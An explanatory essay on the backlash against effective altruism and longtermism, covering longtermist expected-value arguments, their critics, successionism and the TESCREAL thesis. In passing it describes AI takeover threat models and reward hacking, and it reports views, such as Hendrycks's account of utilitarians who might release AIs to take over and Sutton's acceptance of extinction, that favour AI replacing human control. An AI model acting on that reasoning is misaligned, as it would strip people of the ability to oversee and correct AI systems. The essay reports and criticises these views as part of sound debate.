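# The backlash against effective altruism and longtermism, and its effect on AI safety

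## What effective altruists and longtermists propose

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members hold longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Both have drawn hostility from an unusual mix of people: philosophers, researchers on the social harms of AI, the political left, technology investors and, since 2025, senior US officials. This hostility matters outside philanthropy because effective altruists funded and staffed much of the early work in AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. Attacks on the movement can therefore harm AI safety, whatever the critics think about AI.

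### From a drowning child to a movement

The argument behind effective altruism is decades older than the name. By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had left at least nine million people destitute in East Bengal, and the rest of the world had given about £65 million towards the £464 million that a year's relief would cost. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1972) asked what people in rich countries owed the refugees. He argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. His example was that someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with the child's life.

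Few people object to that. But the principle doesn't mention how far away the child is or how many other people could help and don't, and Singer denied that either fact lessens the obligation. He concluded that giving to famine relief is a duty. In his view, a person who buys new clothes to look well-dressed, when the money could have kept someone alive, has done something wrong and not merely missed a chance to be generous.

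Singer argues that people should give, but leaves it fairly open where. Effective altruists added that donations should go where they are most cost-effective. In November 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, launched Giving What We Can, a society for people who pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most cost-effective charities they can find. A tenth is far less than Singer's reasoning demands, and presumably easier to persuade people to give. The society had 64 members after a year. By December 2024 over 9,000 people had signed the pledge, according to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

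The name "effective altruism" dates from late 2011. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) recounts that MacAskill wrote to colleagues at 80,000 Hours, a sister organisation that gives career advice, to complain that "do-gooder" was the best word they had. He later explained that the team was just starting to see that good marketing was important.

Effective altruists choose causes by asking how many individuals a problem affects and how badly, how little money others already spend on it, and how much good additional money would do. These criteria led them to malaria and other diseases of poor countries, then to the billions of animals on factory farms, whose interests few donors consider. The criteria also led them to catastrophic risks, mainly engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

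The dominant funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell 2017). It became independent in June 2017. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that the couple had given over $4 billion through it and estimated that its health grants had saved more than 100,000 lives.

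AI receives a smaller share of this money than one would expect from the public debate. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the 2025 total at over $1 billion, including $157 million for technical AI safety research, not counting AI policy grants. Global health and farm animals together received over $400 million, according to *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). For 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommended health programmes from $175 million to $1 billion, an increase it described as a one-off surge.

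### Weak and strong longtermism

Someone who accepts that distance in space makes no moral difference may well wonder whether distance in time does. Weak longtermism holds that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well, which leaves room for many other concerns. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends the much stronger claim that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today.

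Greaves and MacAskill argued that in the most important decisions people now face, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. "The far future" means everything after some surprisingly distant date, say 100 years from now. These decisions are how a society or a donor should spend money when any cause is eligible, and which career a person should choose. The thesis is comparative and does not imply that saving lives today does little good. Greaves and MacAskill took insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for around $4,000, as roughly the most good that money can reliably do in the near term. They argued that some long-term projects have a higher expected value (the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability), because far more people may live later than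 are alive now.

One objection is that the effects of most actions fade, or become impossible to predict, long before a century is up. Greaves and MacAskill accepted this for many decisions, but looked for what they called persistent states, conditions that the world would stay in for an extremely long time once it reached them. If the world might soon settle into a better or worse persistent state, and people now can change the odds, the effect of their actions does not fade. Extinction is the clearest example, because humanity is not expected to evolve again.

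The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Hardly anyone needs a theory of value to see that extinction would be bad, but judging that a surviving civilisation has lost most of its potential requires some idea of what that potential was.

Longtermists have lately put more weight on the harder task of improving the future we get if we survive. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calls this "Flourishing" and separates it from "Surviving", which means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. For example, if the chance of survival is 80%, and the future we should expect if we survive is only 10% as good as the best feasible one, then removing all risk to survival adds 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%). Raising the surviving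 future to the best feasible one adds 72% (80% × 90%), which is 36 times as much.

The result depends heavily on the 10% figure. If a surviving future were already 90% as good as it could be, the same calculation would give 18% for survival and 8% for flourishing, reversing the ranking. MacAskill's main doubt was whether anyone can do much about flourishing, so he claimed only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. He also rejected aiming for a fixed utopia, writing that we have almost no idea what the best futures look like and should aim for a society that is still able to find out. The flourishing agenda is work on making the future very good, beyond ensuring that there is one. It matters to the backlash because it makes questions about what a good future contains explicit.

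### How they came to AI

Longtermists saw advanced AI as another route into a persistent state. Greaves and MacAskill described two ways this could happen. An AI system far more capable than humans might seize resources and power to pursue its own goals, and humans might never regain them. Or a dictator might use such a system to achieve world domination, crush all opposition and hand control to an AI successor with the same ideology. In either case, the future might be heavily populated and still go badly for as long as civilisation lasts.

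Early concerns about AI safety were philosophical. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned it into an engineering programme by setting out five research problems. One was reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Another was how people can supervise systems whose work is too extensive or difficult for them to check.

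Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety work in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT and eight before Britain set up the first government AI safety institute. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill described it as the only major foundation with a key focus on the subject, and put its spending at under $30 million a year. The field was so small that small grants could have a large effect. In 2019, Coefficient Giving says, a $250,000 grant went to a student side project, a summer programme for would-be safety researchers, whose first cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, takes several cohorts of around 100 each year and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A funder is likely to highlight its successes, but little other funding was available for such work at the time.

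Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describe many effective altruists taking jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the belief that AI could do humanity enormous good and could also destroy it. According to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Scribner also cites reporting by Time on deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, though neither its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. "EA-linked" can therefore mean a member, a grantee, or a colleague of either, and the movement's critics do not always say which they mean.

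### AI safety and AI ethics

AI ethics is a separate field from AI safety, with research and advocacy centred on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says both fields took formal shape from the mid-2010s, as organisations began to adopt AI systems. They tend to explain failure differently. If a hiring model marks down women, a safety researcher is apt to ask whether the designers gave it the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher will ask whose past decisions it learned from and who gains from using it.

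AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. But by their keyword count, half of the researchers with two or more papers had touched on both subjects. They also describe a long-standing complaint among ethics researchers that attention to speculative catastrophes draws money and talent away from harms already happening to marginalised people.

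Open hostility between AI ethics and AI safety is rare in the research literature, however. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to sort about 3,500 papers by how they treated the other field. About 95% fell under "disengagement", though this may only mean that most papers are about something else. Only 32 fell under "radical confrontation", the category for efforts to discredit the other side, and ethics papers were more likely to do so than safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn against assuming that all safety researchers are committed to strong longtermism. They are right, because anyone who thinks AI could kill people now alive has reason enough to work on preventing it, whatever they believe about the distant future.

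### The backlash in outline

The backlash began with written criticism. By December 2020, Masrani's *Against Longtermism* was attacking strong longtermism as a licence to ignore the near term, and in 2021 the philosopher Alice Crary published *Against 'Effective Altruism'* in the journal Radical Philosophy. In October 2022, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* described longtermism as a growing strain of a movement popular with an elite group in technology and politics. The next month, FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the movement's best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. By late 2023, prominent technology investors were also attacking the movement. In 2024, the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on "TESCREAL", an acronym that groups effective altruism and longtermism with five other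 ideologies. Senior US officials began attacking the movement in 2025, and their attacks grew sharper in 2026. That September, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Puel (2026) reports in *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?* that in October The Economist called effective altruism the most important idea of the century.

It is unclear how much the backlash has harmed AI safety in money, recruits, laws and allies, and whether the movement's values provoked it. One possible cause is value content, meaning what a movement says a good future consists of. Others are members' conduct, the power that their money bought, and the profits that AI regulation would threaten. The cause matters for what longtermists should do next. If people dislike the longtermist picture of a good future, advocates of the flourishing agenda should expect more hostility, because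 they emphasize that picture. Presenting a different picture will change little if the cause is a fraud or an investor's stake in fast AI development.

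## Objections to the future that longtermists value

Strong longtermism depends on the calculation that, because so many people could live in the future, slightly improving its prospects may do more good than anything else we could do today. Some critics dispute this calculation, while others suspect that it is correct given its assumptions but object to the morality behind it or fear what its believers might do.

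### The argument from the size of the future

The argument has four steps:

1. A good life is worth the same whenever someone lives it, and two such lives are worth twice as much as one.
2. Civilisation could last so long, or spread so far, that nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born.
3. People today can slightly change the odds that this future comes about, or how well it goes.
4. With so many lives at stake, even a slight change in those odds has more expected value than the best things people can do for the present.

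*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 (ten trillion) stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of more than 10^13 potential lives. If minds could run on computers, the loss is about 10^29 potential lives a second.

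Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than advancing technology as fast as possible. He reasoned that galaxies last for billions of years and our actions are unlikely to delay their settlement by more than decades, so whether our descendants settle them matters far more than when. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years.

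The longtermist argument about extinction only works if it is a loss when possible people never come to exist. On a "person-affecting" view, outcomes matter only for people who exist now or will exist anyway. Bostrom accepted that, on this view, extinction would take perhaps 40 years, on average, from each person alive, which is terrible but comparable to world poverty or disease. A person-affecting view could even favour developing technology faster, if that might save people now alive from dying of old age. Two people who agree on all the facts about AI could therefore still disagree about how fast to build it.

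Ten years later, Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gave a version that leaves out space travel and computer minds. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. At about a century per life, that makes 10^16 future lives. Now suppose someone reduces the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-8:

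10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

That is a hundred million expected lives from a change in the odds that nobody could ever detect. With computer minds included, Bostrom put the potential at 10^52 lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point comes to 10^30 expected lives. (He printed 10^20, which undersells his own inputs by a factor of ten billion.)

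Greaves and MacAskill tried to show that the conclusion doesn't depend on the most extravagant numbers. They used three estimates of how many beings we should expect to live in the future, the lowest of which assumes that nobody ever settles space or creates a conscious computer. They then estimated how many lives $100 would save, in expectation, if spent on each of three risks, and compared the results with the 0.025 lives that $100 of bednets saves.

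| Expected lives saved per $100 | Main estimate (10^24 future beings) | Low estimate (10^18) | Restricted estimate (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the restricted estimate, bednets are far more cost-effective than asteroid detection and slightly more cost-effective than pandemic preparation. Only AI safety spending still does better than bednets, and its figures have the weakest support of the three. Greaves and MacAskill assumed at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century, and assumed that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. They acknowledged that there is no hard quantitative evidence for such estimates. They thought both numbers very conservative and considered it unreasonable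 to hold numbers low enough to reverse the result, though they called that judgment contentious. Someone who is sceptical about space settlement and digital minds can therefore still be a strong longtermist, but the argument would depend mostly on a guess about AI.

Longtermists can also answer person-affecting critics by pointing to the risk from AI. If a badly designed AI took over, the future might still contain an enormous population. The case for making those lives better doesn't depend on believing that it is good to create extra people.

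Even a sound argument for longtermism may support only a limited version of it. Greaves and MacAskill weren't sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney argued in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, and left open whether a more expansive form is plausible.

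### How long will the future last?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts most of the moral assumptions in this reasoning for the sake of argument, but disputes the calculation. Many longtermists think that existential risk is high. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the median guess for human extinction at a 2008 Oxford conference was 19%. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) rounded this to 20% per century and asked what would follow.

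If the risk stays at 20% per century, humanity has a 0.8 chance of surviving one century, 0.64 of surviving two, 0.512 of surviving three, and so on. The sum of these chances is the number of centuries we should expect to survive. If r is the risk per century, the sum is (1 − r)/r. For a 20% risk, that is 0.8/0.2 = 4 centuries, which is far less than a billion years.

On this assumption, if humanity survives the present century, we should expect it to last five centuries in total, counting this one. With a billion people alive at a time, that makes about five billion lives. Cutting this century's risk by 10^-8 is then worth 50 lives, compared with a hundred million in Bostrom's example.

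The model also has the surprising result that completely removing this century's risk adds the same expected time whether that risk is 20% or 50%. At 20%, it adds a 20% chance of five centuries, or one century in expectation. At 50%, it adds a 50% chance of two centuries, which is also one century in expectation. In a more dangerous world there is more risk to remove, but the future saved by removing it is shorter. Thorstad's later paper, *High risk, low reward*, concludes that pessimism about existential risk threatens the claim that reducing it has astronomical value.

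Longtermists usually reply that we live in a "time of perils", in which risk is high but will soon fall and stay very low. Bostrom had already given reasons to expect this. Once people live in many self-sustaining space colonies, no disaster on a single planet can kill everyone. A mature civilisation would also have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and might have superintelligent advice about the rest.

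For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to fall dramatically, to an average of less than about two in a million per century. Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect such a fall, and *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* opens with Bostrom's 10^16 passage as an example of how people inflate the value of reducing risk.

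But longtermists don't need to be confident that risk will fall. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* points out that Thorstad's result holds only if there is almost no chance of risk ever falling close to zero. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that risk will fall to one in a million per century after this century. The same 10^-8 cut is then worth about a million lives, which is a hundredth of Bostrom's figure and 20,000 times Thorstad's. This seems right to me only if the 10% is reasonable, and there is very little evidence either way.

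### Tiny probabilities and present suffering

Émile Torres, a former supporter of longtermism, became one of its fiercest critics with two essays in 2021, in Current Affairs and Aeon. Torres argued that present suffering seems almost insignificant to people who compare it with trillions of future lives. Climate change was a central example. It may kill huge numbers of people, mostly in countries that did little to cause it, but a longtermist who expects humanity to survive it has reason to work on something else. Torres also feared that people who believed so much was at stake could use that belief to excuse terrible acts.

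Some of Bostrom's writing supports the charge. He wrote that one might argue that even the tiniest cut in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain, and he warned against wasting altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". But he added that minimising existential risk is only a rule of thumb, because there are other moral ends.

Greaves and MacAskill addressed the fear of atrocities by asking whether strong longtermism would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution made the world more liberal and democratic in the long run. They answered that it wouldn't, because prohibitions on serious wrongs are absolute or nearly so, and because there is almost always another way to achieve the same long-term good without the wrong. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. This is a good reply for anyone who believes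 in such prohibitions, but a strict utilitarian doesn't, and can use only the second argument.

Torres is right that strong longtermism neglects present suffering, because it implies that the next donation would usually do more good elsewhere. Defenders often point out that effective altruists still give a great deal to global health. That is true, but it describes how the movement behaves and does not defend the thesis. Torres would be wrong, though, to infer from the thesis where most of the movement's money goes.

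A related worry is about gambling on long odds, which philosophers call "fanaticism". Greaves and MacAskill gave an example in which you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but if you take it, a thousand people will almost certainly die for nothing. Most people think it is at least permissible to save the thousand.

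It is surprisingly hard to build a theory that rejects gambles on tiny chances of vast benefits. Imagine a long series of gambles, starting with a modest benefit for certain. Each gamble offers a slightly lower chance of a much larger benefit than the one before, and the last offers a minuscule chance of something vast. If each step is an improvement, the last gamble is better than the first. To avoid this conclusion, a theory must imply that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight drop in the odds, which also seems wrong.

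Greaves and MacAskill also denied that the relevant probabilities are so tiny. On their figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and people wear cycle helmets to guard against smaller risks. For a single donor giving $10,000, the chance is only one in ten billion. They called fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail, and only tentatively concluded that the argument holds.

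The objection is strongest against people who think a catastrophe is very unlikely but still want to prioritise preventing it. Anyone who accepts odds like Ord's has enough reason to prioritise it for the sake of people alive today.

### Impartiality and ordinary moral life

Alice Crary's 2021 essay criticises effective altruists for trying to judge outcomes from an impartial standpoint, which means setting aside their own attachments and point of view. She argues that nobody can see what matters from that standpoint, because recognising cruelty or injustice takes a trained sensitivity to particular people and circumstances. In her view, someone who gives up that sensitivity in order to be objective loses sight of what they wanted to assess. She thinks that effective altruists therefore undervalue struggles for justice whose results can't be measured.

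Amia Srinivasan, an Oxford philosopher, made a related complaint in 2015 when she reviewed MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* for the London Review of Books. She argued that effective altruists, by asking what difference one more person's money or career would make, assume that everyone else will carry on as before. That assumption suits a donor choosing a charity but works poorly for political movements, which succeed when many people act together, even though hardly any one of them makes a measurable difference. She also worried that effective altruism leaves existing power alone, an objection that belongs with the charge of elitism.

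Defenders can reply that longtermism doesn't require anyone to be a utilitarian. Greaves and MacAskill argued for it from the much weaker principle that a person ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and no serious moral prohibition applies. This principle allows a parent to save their own child first, whatever the stakes. It also fits the common view that people in wartime may have to give up their ordinary freedom to enjoy luxuries or live with their families.

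They also noticed that part of Srinivasan's point can support their case. Many people think that at least some soldiers, voters and people who cut their carbon emissions have a duty to act, even though each makes almost no difference to any other individual. The natural explanation is that small effects on a great many people add up, which is what longtermists say about the future.

None of this would satisfy Crary, because the weaker principle still assumes that we can rank outcomes from no particular point of view. But her alternative helps little with the choices effective altruists started with. A person with £1,000 to give must choose between strangers in different countries whom they will never meet. Close attention to particular people can't settle that choice, and refusing to compare them leaves it to chance or to whichever charity advertises best.

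### Dignity, family and nation

Conservative and religious critics share some of Crary's distrust of impartiality. They hold that each person has a dignity that nobody may sacrifice for a greater total good, and that we owe more to our children, neighbours and compatriots than to strangers. In *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism*, a column for the conservative site Townhall, Atwell (2026) criticised "AI-driven morality" for the harm it does to people. An internal White House memo accused the movement of putting shrimp over families.

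Impartiality looks worst when applied to the family. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, takes two examples from Peter Singer's book *The Life You Can Save*. Singer admired the doctor Paul Farmer, who thought it a "failure of empathy" that he loved his own daughter more than other children. He also praised the philanthropist Zell Kravinsky, who had said he would not let many children die so that his own could live. Utilitarians can reply that children do better when their parents favour them, but most parents will find that a strange reason to love a child.

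Singer answered the White House in October 2026, in an essay that Jamil (2026) posted as *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*. He wrote that donors had given $1.4 billion to charities that GiveWell expects to save over 340,000 lives, and contrasted this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that effective altruists care more about shrimp than people, but it doesn't address the claim that Americans should help Americans first, since nearly all of those lives are in poor countries.

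Religious tradition doesn't clearly favour the nationalist side. In January 2025 Vice President JD Vance appealed to the *ordo amoris*, the Christian idea of a proper order of love, to defend putting family and fellow citizens before the rest of the world. The next month Pope Francis replied in a letter to the American bishops that the true order of love is the one in the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helped a foreigner.

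Philosophers have asked whether special duties could defeat longtermism. Andreas Mogensen has examined what he calls "discounting for kinship", the idea that we may give less weight to generations less closely related to us. Greaves and MacAskill replied that plausible versions don't discount by enough. That is clearly true on their main estimate, in which $100 spent on AI safety does about 40 trillion times as much good as $100 spent on bednets. On their restricted estimate the ratio is 4,000, so someone who gives a distant descendant less than 1/4,000 of the weight they give a living neighbour would choose the bednets, and plenty of people may well feel that way.

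Loyalty and faith can also be reasons to prevent extinction. Bostrom quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought that we owe loyalty to the human future as a shared project, including our particular cultural traditions and our hopes for our grandchildren. Bostrom added that we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us, and that a God who created humanity would presumably be displeased if we destroyed it. A conservative could accept all these reasons without adding up the value of future lives. But they support keeping humanity going much as it is, and longtermists often want much more.

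### Why longtermists think survival is not enough

MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays, which the research organisation Forethought published in 2025, give a low value to an average future in which humanity survives. Many people will find this bizarre, because they won't see how descendants who are free, healthy and happy could have lost most of what matters.

MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse answered that a single moral mistake can be enough to lose most of a future's value. Many past societies thought themselves civilised while keeping slaves, and ours raises billions of animals in factory farms. A rich and peaceful future might mistreat conscious computers in the same way, and there could be far more of them than humans. It might also divide up the resources of space by a rule that wastes nearly all of them. If the value of a future depends on getting several such things right,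 the losses multiply. For example, a society that gets halfway on each of five independent factors achieves about 3% of what it could have (0.5^5).

MacAskill and Moorhouse then asked whether people would correct these mistakes in time. People might come to agree on the right values as they grew wiser, or groups with different values might trade, so that each got most of what it wanted. They thought neither was very likely to be enough. People who reflect carefully may still disagree widely, many will pursue their own interests, and groups that threaten each other could destroy much of what they would gain from trade.

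The weak point, it seems to me and to many critics of such sums, is the measuring rod.

If value keeps growing with the number of happy beings, a flourishing civilisation confined to Earth scores close to zero, because it leaves the galaxies empty. Most people don't measure value that way. Someone who thinks a good, lasting human civilisation already contains most of what is worth having will rate the average future in which civilisation survives far above 10%, which makes survival the more important goal again. MacAskill and Moorhouse replied that views with an upper limit on value can be demanding too, for instance if a small share of terrible lives can spoil an otherwise excellent world.

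MacAskill wants an open-ended society, which he calls "viatopia", rather than a fixed utopia. In practice, this means preventing any one group from seizing power, preserving a variety of moral views, and delaying irreversible decisions, such as who owns the resources of space.

Bostrom had made a similar case with a thought experiment. Suppose a reliable genie offers humanity any future it wants, and everyone agrees on one. Bostrom argued that there would still be a serious risk that the future they thought best was deeply flawed, so we should keep our options open until we have better judgment. This is a reasonable answer to people who accuse longtermists of imposing a utopia, but it is less reassuring to those who want some options closed for good, above all the option of replacing humanity.

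### Would utilitarians let AI replace us?

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Hendrycks argues that utilitarians at AI companies are closer to this view than they appear. He is criticising total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of wellbeing and gives no special weight to humans. If AIs could feel, they might turn electricity into happiness far more efficiently than people can, and there could be far more of them. Maximising wellbeing would then mean giving them everything. Critics of utilitarianism have long used an imaginary being of this kind, called a "utility monster", to discredit the theory, and Hendrycks thinks AI could make it real.

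Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, but he claims they might risk it. If the public voted to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge, a utilitarian might see this as locking in a poor future, and release AIs that shared utilitarian values and could take over. Hendrycks wants governments to eventually block the influence of such people inside AI companies.

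The evidence about what people believe is mixed. Hendrycks quotes Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman, who wrote in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that total wellbeing would be much greater in a world of digital "super-beneficiaries" than in one of life as we know it. But they also warn that a naive way of respecting such minds could be disastrous for humanity, and they discuss a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get the rest. Hendrycks compares this to keeping humans in a terrarium. But on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, even 0.01% of the Sun's output is about 200,000 times the sunlight now available to us.

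Hendrycks also quotes two people connected with Forethought. Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher who has worked there, argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", which is close to what Hendrycks fears. Tom Davidson, a senior researcher there, wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by a single human. Many people who care about humanity would hesitate over that choice.

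The bluntest successionists in the essay are not effective altruists. Rich Sutton, a Turing Award winner, said it would be "OK" for humanity to go extinct if it were keeping the universe from being the best it could be. Larry Page, Google's former chief executive, reportedly called digital life the natural and desirable next step. Hendrycks classes them as accelerationists, who value intelligence more than happiness. He considers utilitarians the greater danger, partly because the researcher Andrew Critch estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. That figure is one person's guess about the industry, and it doesn't show how many of the 10% are utilitarians or effective altruists. The marriages and shared houses that Hendrycks lists don't show what anyone believes about extinction either.

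His strongest evidence comes from longtermism's founding texts. Bostrom defined "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, so the end of *Homo sapiens* need not count as an existential catastrophe if the right successors carry on. Bostrom also wrote that permanently ruling out any such transformation of human nature might be an existential catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill likewise use "human" to include non-biological descendants of comparable moral status. None of them recommends killing anyone, but they all treat the survival of our species as less than essential.

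Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks that the word "successionism" hides how common it is to want our species replaced, because many people who reject replacement by AI still hope that "posthumans" will take over, as long as they are transformed versions of ourselves, such as uploaded minds. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, also considers effective altruism too open to handing the future to AI. Some effective altruists take the charge seriously. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post on the movement's forum, praises Hendrycks's essay as well informed and urges members to have an answer ready.

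One answer is that utilitarians have strong reasons of their own to fear an AI takeover. An AI that escaped human control would pursue whatever goals it had, and there is no reason to expect these to include anyone's happiness. The AI might not even be conscious. Bostrom listed a future run by unconscious machines as an existential catastrophe because nobody would be there to enjoy it.

This reply works as an argument against careless AI development, but Hendrycks is worried about AIs that utilitarians trust. If the successors would be happy, the argument from the size of the future gives much less reason to prevent an AI takeover than to prevent a pandemic, because the AIs would fill the universe that a pandemic would leave empty. Anyone who finds that conclusion monstrous must value something besides total happiness, such as the people already here or the continuation of human life.

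Hendrycks's alternative is "Eigenism", which weights our concern for others by how closely we are connected to them. It protects humanity from replacement, but it seems to allow people to care very little about foreigners, which is the attitude that Singer set out to change. A utilitarian can reach a safer position without Eigenism by admitting that utilitarianism may be false and that nobody yet knows whether AIs can be happy. Voters who keep humans in charge can change their minds when they know more, but nobody would be left to correct the mistake if humanity died out for the sake of AIs that turned out to feel nothing.

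## The TESCREAL thesis and the replies to it

Most critics of longtermism object to its claims. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres also object to its origins and its ties to other ideologies. They argue that effective altruism and longtermism are two of seven related ideologies that descend from eugenics and now drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that could do most or all of the intellectual work people do.

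Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres promoted longtermism in academic work for about a decade and publicly broke with it at the end of 2019, as Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* recounts. They introduced the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and set out the full case in "The TESCREAL bundle", which the journal First Monday published in April 2024.

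Gebru and Torres reasonably asked why companies spend billions on AGI, and why so many people treat it as the obvious next step, when its promoters don't agree on what it is. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which is sympathetic to the paper, quotes two different definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, while two AI researchers require the program to have its own worries and feelings. According to Jaiswal's summary of the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres looked for an answer in the writings of leading figures, press investigations of who funded whom, and histories of eugenics.

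### What the acronym joins

| Ideology | Central idea | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds, perhaps until they become "posthuman" | The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957 |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, lifespan and growth should expand without limit, preferably through free markets | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
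| Singularitarianism | Superhuman AI is coming fairly soon, and people should help to bring it about | An Extropian coined the word in 1991 |
| Cosmism | Posthumans and conscious machines should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto*, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should apply this to AI above all | The web forum LessWrong, 2009 |
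| Effective altruism | Evidence and reasoning can show how to do the most good | Oxford, 2009 to 2011 |
| Longtermism | Improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority | Oxford, late 2010s |

These are not seven things of the same kind. Transhumanism and longtermism are beliefs, while rationalism and effective altruism are communities that formed around a method, and someone can use the method to choose a malaria charity without having any opinion about posthumans. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the best-known reply to the thesis, defines the seven in much the same way but considers cosmism a near-synonym of extropianism. (Without the C, Brennan points out, the letters would spell REALEST.)

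### The family tree

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock by getting people he considered fit to have more children and preventing others from passing on their traits. From 1909 to 1979 officials in California sterilised people they judged unfit, and Nazi Germany used the programme as a template. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. They date a second wave to about 1990, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of improving people within a single generation and supporters presented enhancement as a personal choice.

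Transhumanism connects the two waves. Julian Huxley became president of the British Eugenics Society two years after he popularised the word. The Extropians were the first organised transhumanist group, and Globaia lists Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky among them. Bostrom later co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and wrote the papers that longtermism grew from.

This is good evidence that transhumanism descends from eugenics, since Huxley was a leading eugenicist and wrote that humanity could transcend itself by controlling heredity. Longtermism's link to eugenics is mainly through Bostrom, and effective altruism's is weak. *Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post by an effective altruist, traces effective altruism to Toby Ord, William MacAskill and ultimately Peter Singer, whose argument was about famine relief. Showing that it also descends from eugenics would take evidence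 that its founders got their ideas from eugenicists or transhumanists, not just that they attended the same conferences.

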